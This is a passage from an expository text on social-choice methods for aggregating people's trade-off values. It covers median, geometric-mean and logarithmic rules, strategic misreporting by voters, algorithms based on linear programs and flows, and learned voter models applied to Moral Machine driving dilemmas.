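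Three conditions support the choice. Unanimity requires that if everyone gives the same answer, that answer is the result. Homogeneity requires that multiplying every answer by t multiplies the result by t, and reciprocity requires that reversing the question turns the result into its reciprocal. These last two are unit and direction independence, respectively, applied to a single pair.

Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, cite a 1983 theorem by the mathematician János Aczél and Saaty, according to which only the geometric mean meets these conditions. As stated, this is too strong, because the median also meets all three when the number of voters is odd. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) includes the missing assumption, describing the geometric mean as the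 only *quasi-arithmetic* mean with reciprocity and homogeneity. A quasi-arithmetic mean transforms every answer by a fixed function, averages the results and transforms the average back.

Homogeneity narrows this family to the geometric mean and the power means, which include the ordinary average. Reciprocity then rules out the power means. For example, the ordinary average of 1 and 9 is 5, but the average of their reciprocals, 1 and 1/9, is 5/9, whose reciprocal is 1.8 rather than 5. The theorem is therefore a good argument against the ordinary average, but it gives no reason to reject the median. The choice between the median and the geometric mean depends on whether the size of an answer should count, or only its rank.

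Saaty also argues that Arrow's impossibility theorem no longer applies once people state ratios instead of rankings. This is partly right, because the geometric-mean rule settles each pair separately, has no dictator, and ranks one activity as worse than another whenever every voter does. The drawback is that a single voter can have a large effect on the result.

### One extreme answer

Suppose voter 3 reports that a gallon is as bad as 3,000 bags instead of 3 and, to stay consistent, that an acre is as bad as 600,000 bags instead of 600. Both geometric means rise tenfold, to 18.2 and 3,302. The logarithmic rule returns the same tied sets, because voter 3's answers already lay above all of them and raising those answers further adds the same amount to each set's score.

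Under the geometric-mean rule, a voter who knows the other ballots can force any consistent outcome. For example, voter 3 honestly wants 200 gallons, 3 bags and 600 bags, and she gets exactly those values by reporting 267 gallons, 13.5 bags and 3,600 bags. The false ballot she needs is itself consistent, so a consistency check wouldn't catch it.

If answers are limited to some range, the danger from a lone voter shrinks quickly as the group grows. To double the result, one voter among n must multiply her answer by 2ⁿ. This factor is 8 with three voters, about a million with 20, and more than 10³⁰ with 100. The largest possible change on Saaty's scale, from 1/9 to 9, moves the result by only 4.5% when one of 100 voters makes it. Organised groups remain a problem, because if a tenth of the voters multiply their answers by ten, the result rises by 26%.

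Limiting the ratios that voters can report also suits trade-offs badly. On a nine-point scale, a voter can't report that an acre is worth 200 gallons, but can report the same trade-off as about 5 gallons for 100 square metres, so the choice of units matters again. And a voter who thinks that a is 9 times as bad as b, and b 9 times as bad as c, can't report that a is 81 times as bad as c, as consistency requires. Saaty handles large ratios by grouping items of similar size into clusters and linking the clusters.

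Honest extremes can do harm too. In an example from Forman and Peniwati, three people compare options A1 and A2 on three equally important criteria. On one criterion, two people favour A2 by 2 to 1 and the other favours A1 by 99 to 1, so the geometric mean favours A1 by 2.9 to 1. Another criterion has the same pattern with a different outlier. On the remaining criterion everyone favours A2 by 9 to 1. Each person's own weighted score puts A2 ahead, yet the combined judgements put A1 ahead, by about 53% to 47%. (If the outliers could say only 9 to 1, A2 would win.)

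Forman and Peniwati don't regard this as a flaw when the members have agreed to act as one body, because then nobody's individual total matters. They recommend averaging each person's final weights instead when members keep their own values. Voters who disagree about gasoline and trash because they care about different things have surely kept their own values.

### Misreporting under the logarithmic rule

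The logarithmic rule limits what exaggeration can achieve, but it isn't strategyproof. In the example, each median came from a different voter, and voter 1 supplied the 2 bags for a gallon. Suppose a tie-break splits the discrepancy evenly, so that a gallon ends up at 1.82 bags. If voter 1 reports (200, 2, 400) instead of her true (100, 2, 200), the medians become 200, 2 and 400. These are consistent, so the rule returns them, and voter 1 gets her 2 bags for a gallon by misreporting her two forest comparisons. Other tie-breaks can be manipulated in the same way, though perhaps by a different voter, because whoever supplied a median that the tie-break changes can restore it by changing her other two answers.

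Voter 1's lie benefits her only if she cares mainly about gasoline and trash. It moves both forest values further from what she believes, and her total logarithmic distance from the result rises from 1.19 to 1.39. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) remarks that judgement aggregation has no canonical definition of manipulation, and how much a theorem shows depends a good deal on the definition it uses.

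Dietrich and List use a demanding standard for resistance to manipulation. A voter can manipulate a question if some false ballot would move the result on that question towards her true answer, whatever happens on the other questions. They prove that if a rule accepts every combination of consistent ballots and nobody can manipulate it, it must settle each question separately and must keep its result when one more voter switches to that result. Their impossibility theorem then implies that, when three or more quantities constrain each other, no such rule can always return a consistent result and also be even-handed between voters and between ballots.

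This result comes closest to answering the question Conitzer and colleagues left open in 2016, of what incentives voters would have to misstate their trade-offs. The theorem covers trade-offs among three or more activities, under any rule that always picks a single outcome. It doesn't apply to the median when there are only two activities. It also doesn't exclude a rule under which no voter gains *overall* by lying, on some measure that takes all the pairs together. Dietrich and List note that people may not use their opportunities to lie, since they may care about telling the truth or may not know the other ballots, as Voter 1 needed to in order to plan her lie.

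The problem does not arise if the same voter is in the middle on every question. Dietrich and List show that this happens if, for any two voters, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every question. That condition is fragile for trade-offs, because swapping the two things compared in one question can break it.

Another option is to take medians on a few chosen pairs and derive the rest, as a court does when it votes only on contract and breach. A voter then can't bring the median on a chosen pair closer to her own view by misreporting, but she can do so for a derived value. If the chosen pairs are the two that involve gasoline, an acre is worth 400 bags, while voter 2 thinks it should be worth 300. If she reports 150 gallons for an acre instead of the 300 she believes, the forest–gasoline median falls to 150 and the derived value of an acre becomes exactly 300 bags.

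| Rule | Consistent result? | Effect of one extreme answer | Where a false ballot can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise median | Not always | Limited | On no pair |
| Geometric mean | Yes, if every ballot is consistent | Unlimited, unless answers have a cap | On any pair |
| Logarithmic | Yes | Limited | On one pair, through answers about others |
| Medians on chosen pairs, the rest derived | Yes | Limited | On derived pairs |

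Consistency, resistance to extremes and honesty are therefore separate properties, and buying one of them doesn't bring the others along.

### What the median ignores

A result from peer review shows that the median's resistance to false reports has a drawback even when ratios need not be consistent with one another. Conference reviewers score a paper on criteria such as novelty and technical quality, then give an overall recommendation. Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia proposed learning one common mapping from criterion scores to recommendations by minimising total disagreement. The organisers of AAAI 2022, a large AI conference, used the method to flag reviews that seemed to weigh the criteria in unusual ways. If all reviewers of a paper agree on its criterion scores, the only version of the method that meets its proposers' three axioms, which include strategyproofness,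 gives each paper the median of its reviewers' recommendations.

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) argue in *No Agreement Without Loss* that the median is too crude, because it gives a paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 the same result as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8. They want one paper to score strictly higher than another whenever its recommendations, suitably matched up with the other's, are never lower and at least one is higher. They call this condition "consistency", but it is unrelated to multiplying ratios. They prove that no continuous rule can meet this condition, respect unanimous recommendations and be strategyproof.

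The proof shows that under every rule of this type, a reviewer can sometimes gain from a false report, as she can by exaggerating under averaging. Suppose both reviewers give paper b the same recommendation c, so its result is c, while paper a gets 4 from one reviewer and 6 from the other. Paper a must score higher than b when c is 4 and lower when c is 6. Since the rule is continuous, the papers tie at some c in between. Now suppose the reviewer who reported 4 really thinks paper a deserves that c. If she reported honestly, paper a would have recommendations of c and 6, compared with c and c for paper b, so its result would be above c. Her false 4 makes the result exactly c, which is what she thinks the paper deserves.

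The theorem is about separate scores for separate papers, so it does not directly apply to three linked trade-offs. But the same insensitivity affects a single pair of activities. If voter 3 raises her answer from 3 bags to 3,000, the median stays at 2. This is good if she is trying to rig the result, but it also happens if she has read an alarming and accurate study of gasoline.

Barceló and colleagues also drop the assumption that reviewers agree on the criterion scores, and without it even the median version is not strategyproof. The common mapping must not give a lower recommendation for higher scores, so one reviewer's scores can restrict the result for another reviewer's paper. In their example, a reviewer escapes such a restriction by moving one criterion score just past a colleague's. She can make this change as small as she likes without reducing her gain.

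### Ranges instead of numbers

Many people would rather give a range, such as "between 1 and 4 bags", than a single number. *Aggregating value ranges* (Farfel and Conitzer, 2011) proposed combining these ranges one end at a time, so that the group's range runs from the median lower bound to the median upper bound.

The alternative of including every value that a majority finds acceptable can leave gaps in the range. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, gives the example of three people whose ranges are 1 to 6, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5. A majority accepts the values from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, but not those in between. In law, which is Miller's subject, such a gap could make it defamatory to call someone a moderate but not to call them a liberal or a conservative. The two medians give a single range, from 2 to 5.

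Miller studies a wider family, the endpoint rules, which pick the p-th lowest lower bound and the q-th highest upper bound, with p + q no larger than the number of voters plus one. The most permissive of these rules, with p = q = 1, gives the range from the lowest bound anyone gave to the highest. Suppose each voter has a favourite range, and prefers one range to another whenever each end of the first lies between the corresponding ends of her favourite and the second. Miller proves that the endpoint rules are then exactly the rules that are strategyproof, ignore who cast which ballot, and shift the result by a constant whenever everyone's range shifts by that constant. A strategyproof rule must treat the two ends separately, and Moulin's theorem about single numbers then applies to each end. On a logarithmic scale, shifting every range by a constant means changing the units, so for trade-offs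 the last condition is unit independence.

Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, adds the requirement of efficiency, which means that no other range would suit someone better and nobody worse. With an odd number of voters, the only efficient and strategyproof rule that treats voters alike is to take the median of each end of the range, and with an even number no such rule exists. There are more such rules when voters report single numbers, because a designer can add fixed ballots to shift the median and the rule is still efficient.

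Groups can also gain by coordinating false reports, which they can't do when the median picks a single number. If three voters want ranges of 1 to 6, 4 to 9, and 3 to 7, the medians give 3 to 7. If the first two both report 1 to 9, the result is 1 to 9, which they both prefer if the first cares mostly about the lower end and the second mostly about the upper end. Yu proves that the only rules that prevent such deals fix one end of the range in advance or depend on one person's report alone, and even that person can't always get the range she wants.

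These theorems cover one range at a time. For three or more activities, Conitzer and colleagues suggested combining the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, but the result then depends again on which way each question is asked. Suppose a voter thinks an acre is worth 100 to 200 gallons and a gallon is worth 1 to 2 bags, so that an acre is worth 100 to 400 bags. Her lower bounds are consistent, since 100 × 1 = 100. If she is instead asked how many gallons a bag is worth, she says ½ to 1. Her lower bounds now make an acre worth 100 bags and a bag worth half a gallon, which implies that an acre is worth 50 gallons, but her stated lower bound is still 100. The rule would have to adjust her lower bounds even though her answers are consistent.

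### Splitting an activity into its effects

Whoever runs the vote must also decide what voters compare. Conitzer and colleagues suggest breaking each activity into attributes, such as gasoline's contributions to global warming and to energy dependence, and asking people to value those. People may find it easier to compare carbon dioxide with methane than gasoline with trash, and the same few attributes may apply to many activities. However, splitting activities into attributes can change the resulting trade-offs.

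In their example, everyone agrees that a unit of gasoline causes one unit of warming and one unit of energy dependence. The voters value these harms in units of trash.

| | Warming | Energy dependence | Gasoline in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A direct vote makes gasoline as bad as 3 units of trash, while a vote on each attribute makes it as bad as 1 + 1 = 2 units. Voters 1 and 2 agree on the total for different reasons, and in the attribute vote each loses on the harm that worries them most. If a unit of trash is charged at 50 cents, the matching gasoline tax is $1.50 under the direct vote and $1 under the attribute vote.

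An official who wants a low tax would therefore split gasoline into its separate harms, which changes the result without altering any ballots. With other opinions, splitting can raise the value. If voter 3 put both harms at 2, the direct vote would still give 3, but the attribute vote would give 4. Splitting can even override a unanimous public. Suppose there are three attributes, and each of three voters gives 10 to a different one and 1 to the other two. Every voter thinks gasoline is as bad as 12 units of trash, but the attribute vote gives 3.

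The ordinary average gives the same result with or without splitting (8/3 in the table), because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums. But it fails reciprocity and gives inconsistent ratios. The geometric mean respects multiplication but not addition, so it gives 2.62 for a direct vote and 2.52 after splitting. Trade-offs require both operations, because people multiply to convert one activity into another and add to total an activity's harms.

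Whoever draws up the list of attributes also has power over the result. Officials who fix the list in advance may leave out a harm that some voters care about. If participants can add to it, the list may grow without control or count the same harm twice, for example by including both "warming" and "climate damage" for gasoline. Attributes can also be split further, as when methane is divided into a warming effect and a risk of explosion.

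The list of options can matter as much as the list of attributes. Saaty acknowledges that in one version of the analytic hierarchy process, adding copies of an option can reverse the order of the others. Suppose A beats B by 4 to 1 on one criterion and loses by 1 to 3 on another, with equal weights. Scaling the scores on each criterion to sum to 1 gives A 52.5% and B 47.5%. Adding an exact copy of A changes the shares to 32.2% each for A and its copy and 35.6% for B, so B now wins. Saaty regards such reversals as a natural part of decision making but offers another mode of calculation for people who want to prevent them. A public body would need to choose the mode before anyone sees the scores.

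### Fake voters

All these results about honesty assume one ballot per person. Conitzer and colleagues warn that on the internet one user may take part under several identities, and that the median is quite vulnerable to this. If the votes are 1, 2 and 3, the voter who wants 3 can open two more accounts and report 3, her true view, from each, which raises the median from 2 to 3.

In a larger vote, the damage depends on how the honest answers are spread. With 1,001 honest voters, 100 fake ballots at the top move the median from the 501st honest answer to the 551st. Those two answers may be almost equal or may belong to opposite camps. Once the fake ballots outnumber the honest ones, whoever controls them can choose the median.

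Conitzer and colleagues mention three defences: making extra accounts laborious to obtain, looking for suspicious patterns in the network of social ties between voters, and monitoring identities. The first deters people with little at stake, but it would do less to stop a fuel company facing a tax on every gallon it sells.

### Paying for informed answers

The remaining worry is that honest voters may not have bothered to learn anything. Websites that collect product ratings have a similar problem, because there is never a final verdict on a product to check ratings against. *Peer prediction* works without one by paying people according to how well their answers predict other people's.

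The simplest version pays participants for being close to later answers, which can even penalize those who know more. A chemist might know that landfills leak more methane than the public believes, and therefore think a gallon is as bad as 1 bag. If she expects later participants to say 3, she earns the most by saying 3 herself. Conitzer and colleagues therefore want participants to share what they know, and they consider a strict division between experts, who teach the relevant facts, and voters, who then choose x.

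More careful versions use the fact that people's own views usually affect their forecasts of other people's views. Someone who liked a product tends to expect more people to like it than someone who hated it does. The scheme pays each participant according to how well the forecast implied by their answer fits another participant's answer. If the designer knows how people's views are correlated, and everyone else is honest, honesty earns the most on average. In a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, participants also forecast the other answers, and they earn more for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people forecast. The designer then needs to know less in advance.

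These conditions are hard to meet for trade-offs. If everyone expects everyone else to say 2 bags, a person may earn the most by saying 2, whatever she thinks. Someone may also know that her values are unusual, so her own view doesn't change her forecast of other people's views. And a gasoline dealer may be willing to give up a small payment for a chance to lower x.

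## Computation and simulated votes

A person can work out the logarithmic rule's result by hand for three activities and three voters. With more activities, changing one value forces changes to many others, so a larger vote needs an algorithm. A fast algorithm was not guaranteed to exist. The Kemeny rule, the closest relative among rules for rankings, is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds its result quickly for every large set of ballots, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

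### One score per activity

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the consistency requirement 200 × 2 = 400 becomes log 200 + log 2 = log 400. A society can therefore give each activity a single score, q_a, and calculate the logarithm of the trade-off value from a to b as q_a − q_b. Values that come from scores are always consistent, because (q_a − q_b) + (q_b − q_c) = q_a − q_c. Every consistent set of values also comes from some list of scores, which can be found by giving one activity a score of 0 and each other activity the logarithm of its value in units of that one. The search is then over one number per activity instead of one per pair.

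Conitzer and colleagues find the best scores with a linear program, an optimisation problem that only adds up its unknowns and multiplies them by constants. Write t_i(a,b) for voter i's answer on a pair and d_i(a,b) for its distance from the result. The program is:

minimise the sum of d_i(a,b) over all voters and pairs, subject to

d_i(a,b) ≥ q_a − q_b − log t_i(a,b)

d_i(a,b) ≥ log t_i(a,b) − q_a + q_b

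The right-hand sides are the gap between the result and the voter's answer, once with each sign, so d_i(a,b) must be at least the size of the gap. Minimising the sum then makes the two equal. Twenty voters and 20 activities give 3,800 distances and 7,600 constraints. If a voter skips a pair, the program leaves out that voter's term for the pair.

Known algorithms solve any linear program in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The logarithm, which follows from the axioms because it makes the choice of units irrelevant, therefore also makes the rule practical to compute. The shortcut of keeping the medians on some well-chosen pairs and deriving the rest can miss the best result. Conitzer and colleagues report an example in which the optimal value differs from the median on every pair.

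### Hill climbing

They also tried a simpler method called hill climbing, which starts from arbitrary scores and improves one activity's score at a time while holding the others fixed. If a voter thinks a is twice as bad as b, her answer implies that a's score should be b's current score plus log 2. Each answer involving a implies a score for a in this way, and the best new score for a is the median of these implied scores.

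Take the three voters from Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer's example. In base-2 logarithms, where a score one higher means twice as bad, their answers are:

| | Gasoline minus trash | Trash minus deforestation | Gasoline minus deforestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With every score at 0, the total distance is 14. The implied votes on gasoline are then the six numbers in the first and last columns, and their median is 1. Raising gasoline's score to 1 cuts the total to the minimum, 12, and the method stops.

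Hill climbing can also stop before it reaches the best scores. Zhang and colleagues give an example with six activities and a single, inconsistent ballot. The voter says that activity 1 should score one more than activity 4, activity 2 one more than 5, and activity 3 one more than 6, and that every other pair should be equal. Giving all six the same score is best, with a loss (total distance) of 3. Suppose hill climbing starts with activities 1 to 3 at 1 and activities 4 to 6 at 0, where the loss is 6. Activity 1's implied votes are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so it stays at 1. The other activities also keep their scores. Lowering activities 1 to 3 to 0 together would halve the loss, but the method changes only one score at a time.

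A small change to the ballot makes hill climbing slow instead. If the voter thinks activity 1 should score 0.001 more than activity 2, the scores of the first three activities fall by only 0.001 per round, so they need about a thousand rounds.

### Loops of swaps

Hill climbing does not show whether it has reached the minimum. Zhang and colleagues found a way to prove that a result is optimal, which also led them to a faster exact algorithm.

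The idea is close to the official who swapped forest, gasoline and trash in a circle and ended up with extra trash. Imagine an official who can swap at individual voters' rates. Voter 1 thinks a unit of gasoline is as bad as 2 units of trash, and voter 2 thinks 2 units of trash are as bad as 4 of gasoline. Going round this loop multiplies the gasoline by 4, or adds 2 in base-2 logarithms. Suppose the official may use each answer once, in either direction, and must finish each loop with the activity it began with. With the three voters above, four loops use up all nine answers:

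| Loop | Whose answers | Gain in base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline, trash, gasoline | Voter 1, voter 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Trash, deforestation, trash | Voter 1, voter 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Gasoline, deforestation, gasoline | Voter 1, voter 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Gasoline, trash, deforestation, gasoline | Voter 3, voter 2, voter 2 | 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 |

The gains add up to 12, and this proves that no consistent set has a loss below 12. At consistent values, every loop gains exactly 0. Whatever a loop gains at the voters' rates must therefore come from gaps between their answers and the consistent values. Since the official uses each answer only once, those gaps add up to at least 12. Zhang and colleagues give gasoline, trash and deforestation scores of 0, 1 and −1, which have a loss of exactly 12, so nothing can beat them. (The scores 1, 0 and 0 that hill climbing found tie with them.)

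In network terms, each activity is a junction and each answer is a pipe carrying at most one unit. The loops form a circulation, a flow in which as much leaves each junction as enters it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the largest possible gain from a circulation equals the smallest possible loss. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) had already stated this equivalence for rankings fitted to pairwise comparisons. Finding the best circulation is a minimum-cost flow problem, with gains counted as negative costs, which computer scientists have studied for decades. Their algorithms find the circulation, and a shortest-path calculation then recovers the scores from it.

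Conversely, a much faster method for trade-offs would have been a breakthrough on flows. In 2022 Li Chen and colleagues made that breakthrough by working directly on flows. They published an algorithm for minimum-cost flow that runs in almost-linear time, so doubling the input little more than doubles the work. Xu and colleagues used it to compute the logarithmic rule in almost-linear time too.

### Invented electorates

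In 2016 Conitzer and colleagues compared three methods on simulated votes: the linear program, hill climbing with every score starting at 0, and taking medians on a random set of pairs that just links all the activities. They generated the ballots in three ways:

- *Uniform* voters answer every pair at random, with ratios between about 0.37 and 2.72, so their ballots are usually inconsistent.
- *Spanning* voters answer at random on just enough pairs to link the activities, and consistency fills in the rest.
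- *Noise* voters are the ones described earlier, who add random errors to shared true scores.

The tests used up to 20 activities with 20 voters, and up to 100 voters with 10 activities. Hill climbing was much faster than the linear program, and its results were indistinguishable in quality. Conitzer and colleagues could build a case by hand where hill climbing got stuck, but this never seemed to happen with the random ballots.

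Zhang and colleagues ran larger tests on a laptop in 2019. They compared their flow algorithm with hill climbing and with two general-purpose solvers for linear programs. The solvers almost never finished on the large cases. Hill climbing was faster than the flow algorithm on uniform and spanning ballots but slower, sometimes far slower, on noisy ones. When every voter answered every pair, hill climbing was usually as accurate as the exact methods.

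Hill climbing did worse when answers were scarce. In one set of tests, each voter compared a single random pair out of 100 activities. With 100 answers in all, hill climbing's loss was 2.04 times the minimum. The ratio fell to 1.20 with 200 answers, 1.06 with 300, 1.04 with 400 and 1.02 with 500. This is probably because 100 answers give each activity only two implied votes on average, and the median of two votes is a weak guide.

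The ratio of 1.02 describes only the loss, and two sets of values with nearly the same loss can be as far apart as the tied results for gasoline and trash. Zhang and colleagues warn that an approximate outcome is likely to lose the properties that justify the rule, and that people may question its legitimacy. For example, if an agency used hill climbing to set a gasoline tax, a fuel company could rerun the calculation from other starting scores, find a result with a lower loss, and correctly say that the agency had not followed its own rule. If the agency used the flow algorithm instead, it could publish the loops along with the result, and anyone could check by addition that no better result exists.

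These simulations are good evidence about computing time but much weaker evidence about voters. The flow algorithm's guarantees are proven for any ballots, while hill climbing's good record has been shown only for the kinds of ballots the programmers invented. Neither set of tests included a real person's trade-offs. Real answers may cluster on round numbers or split into two opposing groups, and none of the ballot generators was built to produce either pattern.

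Research on voting has the same weakness. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 163 papers with election experiments from three AI conferences and found that 62.3% of the experiments with ranked ballots used only synthetic data. The most popular generator makes every ranking equally likely, and is the counterpart of the uniform voters used for trade-offs. Boehmer and colleagues call this generator highly unrealistic but accept it as a common yardstick.

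### Other powers, and real races

Xu and colleagues generalised the rule in 2024 by raising each distance to a power p before adding. With logarithms of ratios, p = 1 gives the logarithmic rule, and p = 2 gives the geometric-mean rule if every voter answers every pair. They proved that an almost-linear algorithm exists for every p of at least 1. The result is mostly of theoretical interest for powers other than 1 and 2, because the algorithm is too complicated to use in practice.

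The problem is NP-hard for p below 1. Suppose one answer says that a should score one more than b, and another says that b should score one more than a. Equal scores miss both answers by 1, for a loss of 2. If a instead scores one more than b, the scores match the first answer exactly and miss the second by 2, for a loss of 2 to the power p. The two losses are equal when p is 1, but when p is ½ the second is only about 1.41, so the rule satisfies one answer fully instead of compromising. With many activities, minimizing the loss means finding which answers to sacrifice. Xu and colleagues show that this can be as hard as max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

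Xu and colleagues used p = 1 and p = 2 in the contest predictions described earlier. For each method, the table gives the share of contestant pairs it put in the right order and its average error in predicting the margin between the two contestants, scaled so that always predicting a tie has an error of 1.

| | Order, p = 1 | Order, p = 2 | Order, contestants' medians | Margin error, p = 1 | Margin error, p = 2 | Margin error, contestants' medians |
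|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 68.4% | 66.8% | 64.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| Formula 1 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 54.1% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 6.71 |
| Marathons | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.8% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Programming | 65.3% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The medians do badly on margins partly because they ignore who raced whom, so a runner who enters only easy races looks fast. But apart from marathons, the two aggregation rules beat predicting that everyone ties by only 2% to 7%. They predict the order of contestants much better than the margins between them, and the margins correspond to trade-off values. Some of the error is unavoidable because the result of a single race depends partly on luck. Matrix factorisation, a standard prediction technique, did about as well as either rule on most of these measures.

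The contests show that the rule can handle a lot of data. The programming set has 5,338 contestants in 327 contests, and comparing the top 100 in each contest gives about 1.6 million judgements. On the chess data, Xu and colleagues could discard 60% of the judgements at random with only a minor loss of accuracy. When they added Formula 1 drivers who had failed to finish, with a penalty of 1,000 seconds for each missing lap, the p = 2 version became considerably worse than the p = 1 version. The p = 2 version squares the gaps, which gives very large ones disproportionate weight. One extreme ballot can sway the geometric-mean rule for the same reason.

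### Too many kinds of patient

Faster algorithms still need a list of activities, which in some applications nobody could write. If the "activities" are kinds of patient, each combination of attributes is a separate kind. Zhang and colleagues mention a young person who drinks little alcohol and has skin cancer in remission. Three yes-or-no attributes make 8 kinds and 28 pairs. Ten make 1,024 kinds and over 500,000 pairs, and 20 make about a million kinds and 550 billion pairs. Most kinds would never appear in any voter's answers, so the rule would have no basis for scoring them. A model that calculates a patient's score from their attributes would not need the list, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would need a different rule for combining the voters.

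## Learned models of voters: theory and tests on recorded choices

A second approach to trade-offs builds a model of each voter and uses the models' predictions as votes on new cases. Nobody can state trade-off values for a million kinds of patient, but most people can say which of two patients they would treat first. From enough of these choices, a program can estimate how much weight a voter gives to age, waiting time and other features, and use those weights to score any patient.

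### From choices to weights

The simplest models describe an option by a list of numbers, multiply each number by the voter's weight for that feature, and add up the results to get a score, u. The Bradley–Terry model then says that the chance of choosing a over b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the voter's feeling about each option varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve centred on its score, and she picks whichever option she likes better at the time. The resulting curve has much the same shape, but a lead of 1 gives 84%. With either model, the program looks for the weights that make the voter's recorded choices most probable.

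The ratio of two weights gives a trade-off value. Suppose the fitted weights are −0.6 for a gallon of gasoline and −0.3 for a bag of trash. One more gallon lowers a score by as much as two more bags, so the model predicts that the voter will be indifferent between them, and x is 2. Values calculated from one set of weights are always consistent, as with the activity scores in the linear program.

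Choice probabilities alone don't show how much more people value one option than another. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, treating the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much, because a voter with a slight but very reliable preference would produce the same 90%. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, consider this the main limitation of an early kidney-exchange project, which used weights derived from choice probabilities as measures of social benefit.

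### Collect, learn, summarise, aggregate

Noothigattu and colleagues built a complete system of this kind for self-driving cars. It is meant for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid a crash and the law doesn't settle what the car should do. The system works in four steps.

1. *Collect.* Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The data came from the Moral Machine website and contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. Twenty-three features describe each outcome, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them there are of each of 20 types, such as girl, male executive or dog.
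2. *Learn.* The program fits a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each voter's choices.
3. *Summarise.* It averages everyone's weights, feature by feature, to get one model for the whole electorate. A car has a split second to act and can't consult a million models.
4. *Aggregate.* When a dilemma arises, the system scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

The averaging in step 3 is a rule for trade-offs, and it differs from the rules in the earlier sections. The three voters valued a gallon at 2, 1 and 3 bags and an acre of forest at 200, 300 and 600 bags. If each has a weight of −1 for a bag, the averaged weights make a gallon worth 2 bags and an acre worth about 367, and these values are consistent. If voter 3 keeps the same opinions but answers more predictably, the fitted model will make all her weights larger, because larger differences in score mean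 more predictable choices. If her weights are ten times as large, a gallon becomes worth 2.75 bags and an acre about 542.

So decisive voters count for more. This might be good if their decisiveness reflects strong feeling or careful thought, but voters who apply a crude rule without thinking are also very predictable, so they count for more too.

### Why different voting rules pick the same winner

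The system seems to work without anybody choosing among the many possible voting rules. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Copeland's rule gives it one point for each rival it beats in a head-to-head majority vote. These two rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that they pick the same winner when the ballots come from a single model of the right kind.

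The proof uses a relation called swap dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Suppose a model says that a beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 2 to 1, and a beats c by 3 to 1. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, then predicts these rankings from 60 voters:

| With a above b | Voters | With a and b exchanged | Voters |
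|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20 | b, a, c | 15 |
| a, c, b | 10 | b, c, a | 5 |
| c, a, b | 6 | c, b, a | 4 |

Each number on the left is larger than the one on the right, so a swap-dominates b. Alternative a wins under the Borda count, with 81 points to 64 for b and 35 for c. It also wins under Copeland's rule, because it beats both b and c in pairwise comparisons.

Any rule that treats the options alike and never penalises an option for moving up a ballot must pick a, alone or in a tie. Suppose such a rule picked b and not a. If we swap a and b on five of the 20 ballots in the first row, five of the ten in the second and two of the six in the third, each swap moves b up and a down, so b must still win and a must still lose. But the swaps also exchange the two columns of numbers, so the new ballots are the old ones with the names a and b exchanged. Since the rule treats the options alike,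 it must now pick a and not b. This is a contradiction, so a must have been a winner on the original ballots.

Under both the Thurstone–Mosteller and Plackett–Luce models, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others, so the program can pick it without simulating any ballots.

The averaged model also makes choices stable, in that removing losing options never changes the winner under Borda or Copeland. Applying the Borda count directly to voters' rankings doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half the voters rank five outcomes x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Borda picks x from all five but picks y if u and v are unavailable, so a car's choice between x and y would depend on whether two losing outcomes were available.

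However, voting rules that agree on the averaged model may disagree on the individual voters' preferences. Swap dominance is a demanding relation, and *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) notes that it implies dominance by pairwise majority, among other things. In the electorate with two camps, neither x nor y swap-dominates the other, and the choice of rule matters. Averaging the two camps into one model makes the rules agree only because the model no longer represents the division between the camps.

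### How accurate the models are

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. Each dilemma had five options with ten features, and the correct answer was the Borda winner under the true weights. The fitted models picked that winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. In a separate test, the researchers gave the program the true weights so that they could check the averaging step alone. As the number of voters grew, the averaged model's accuracy rose to 93.9%.

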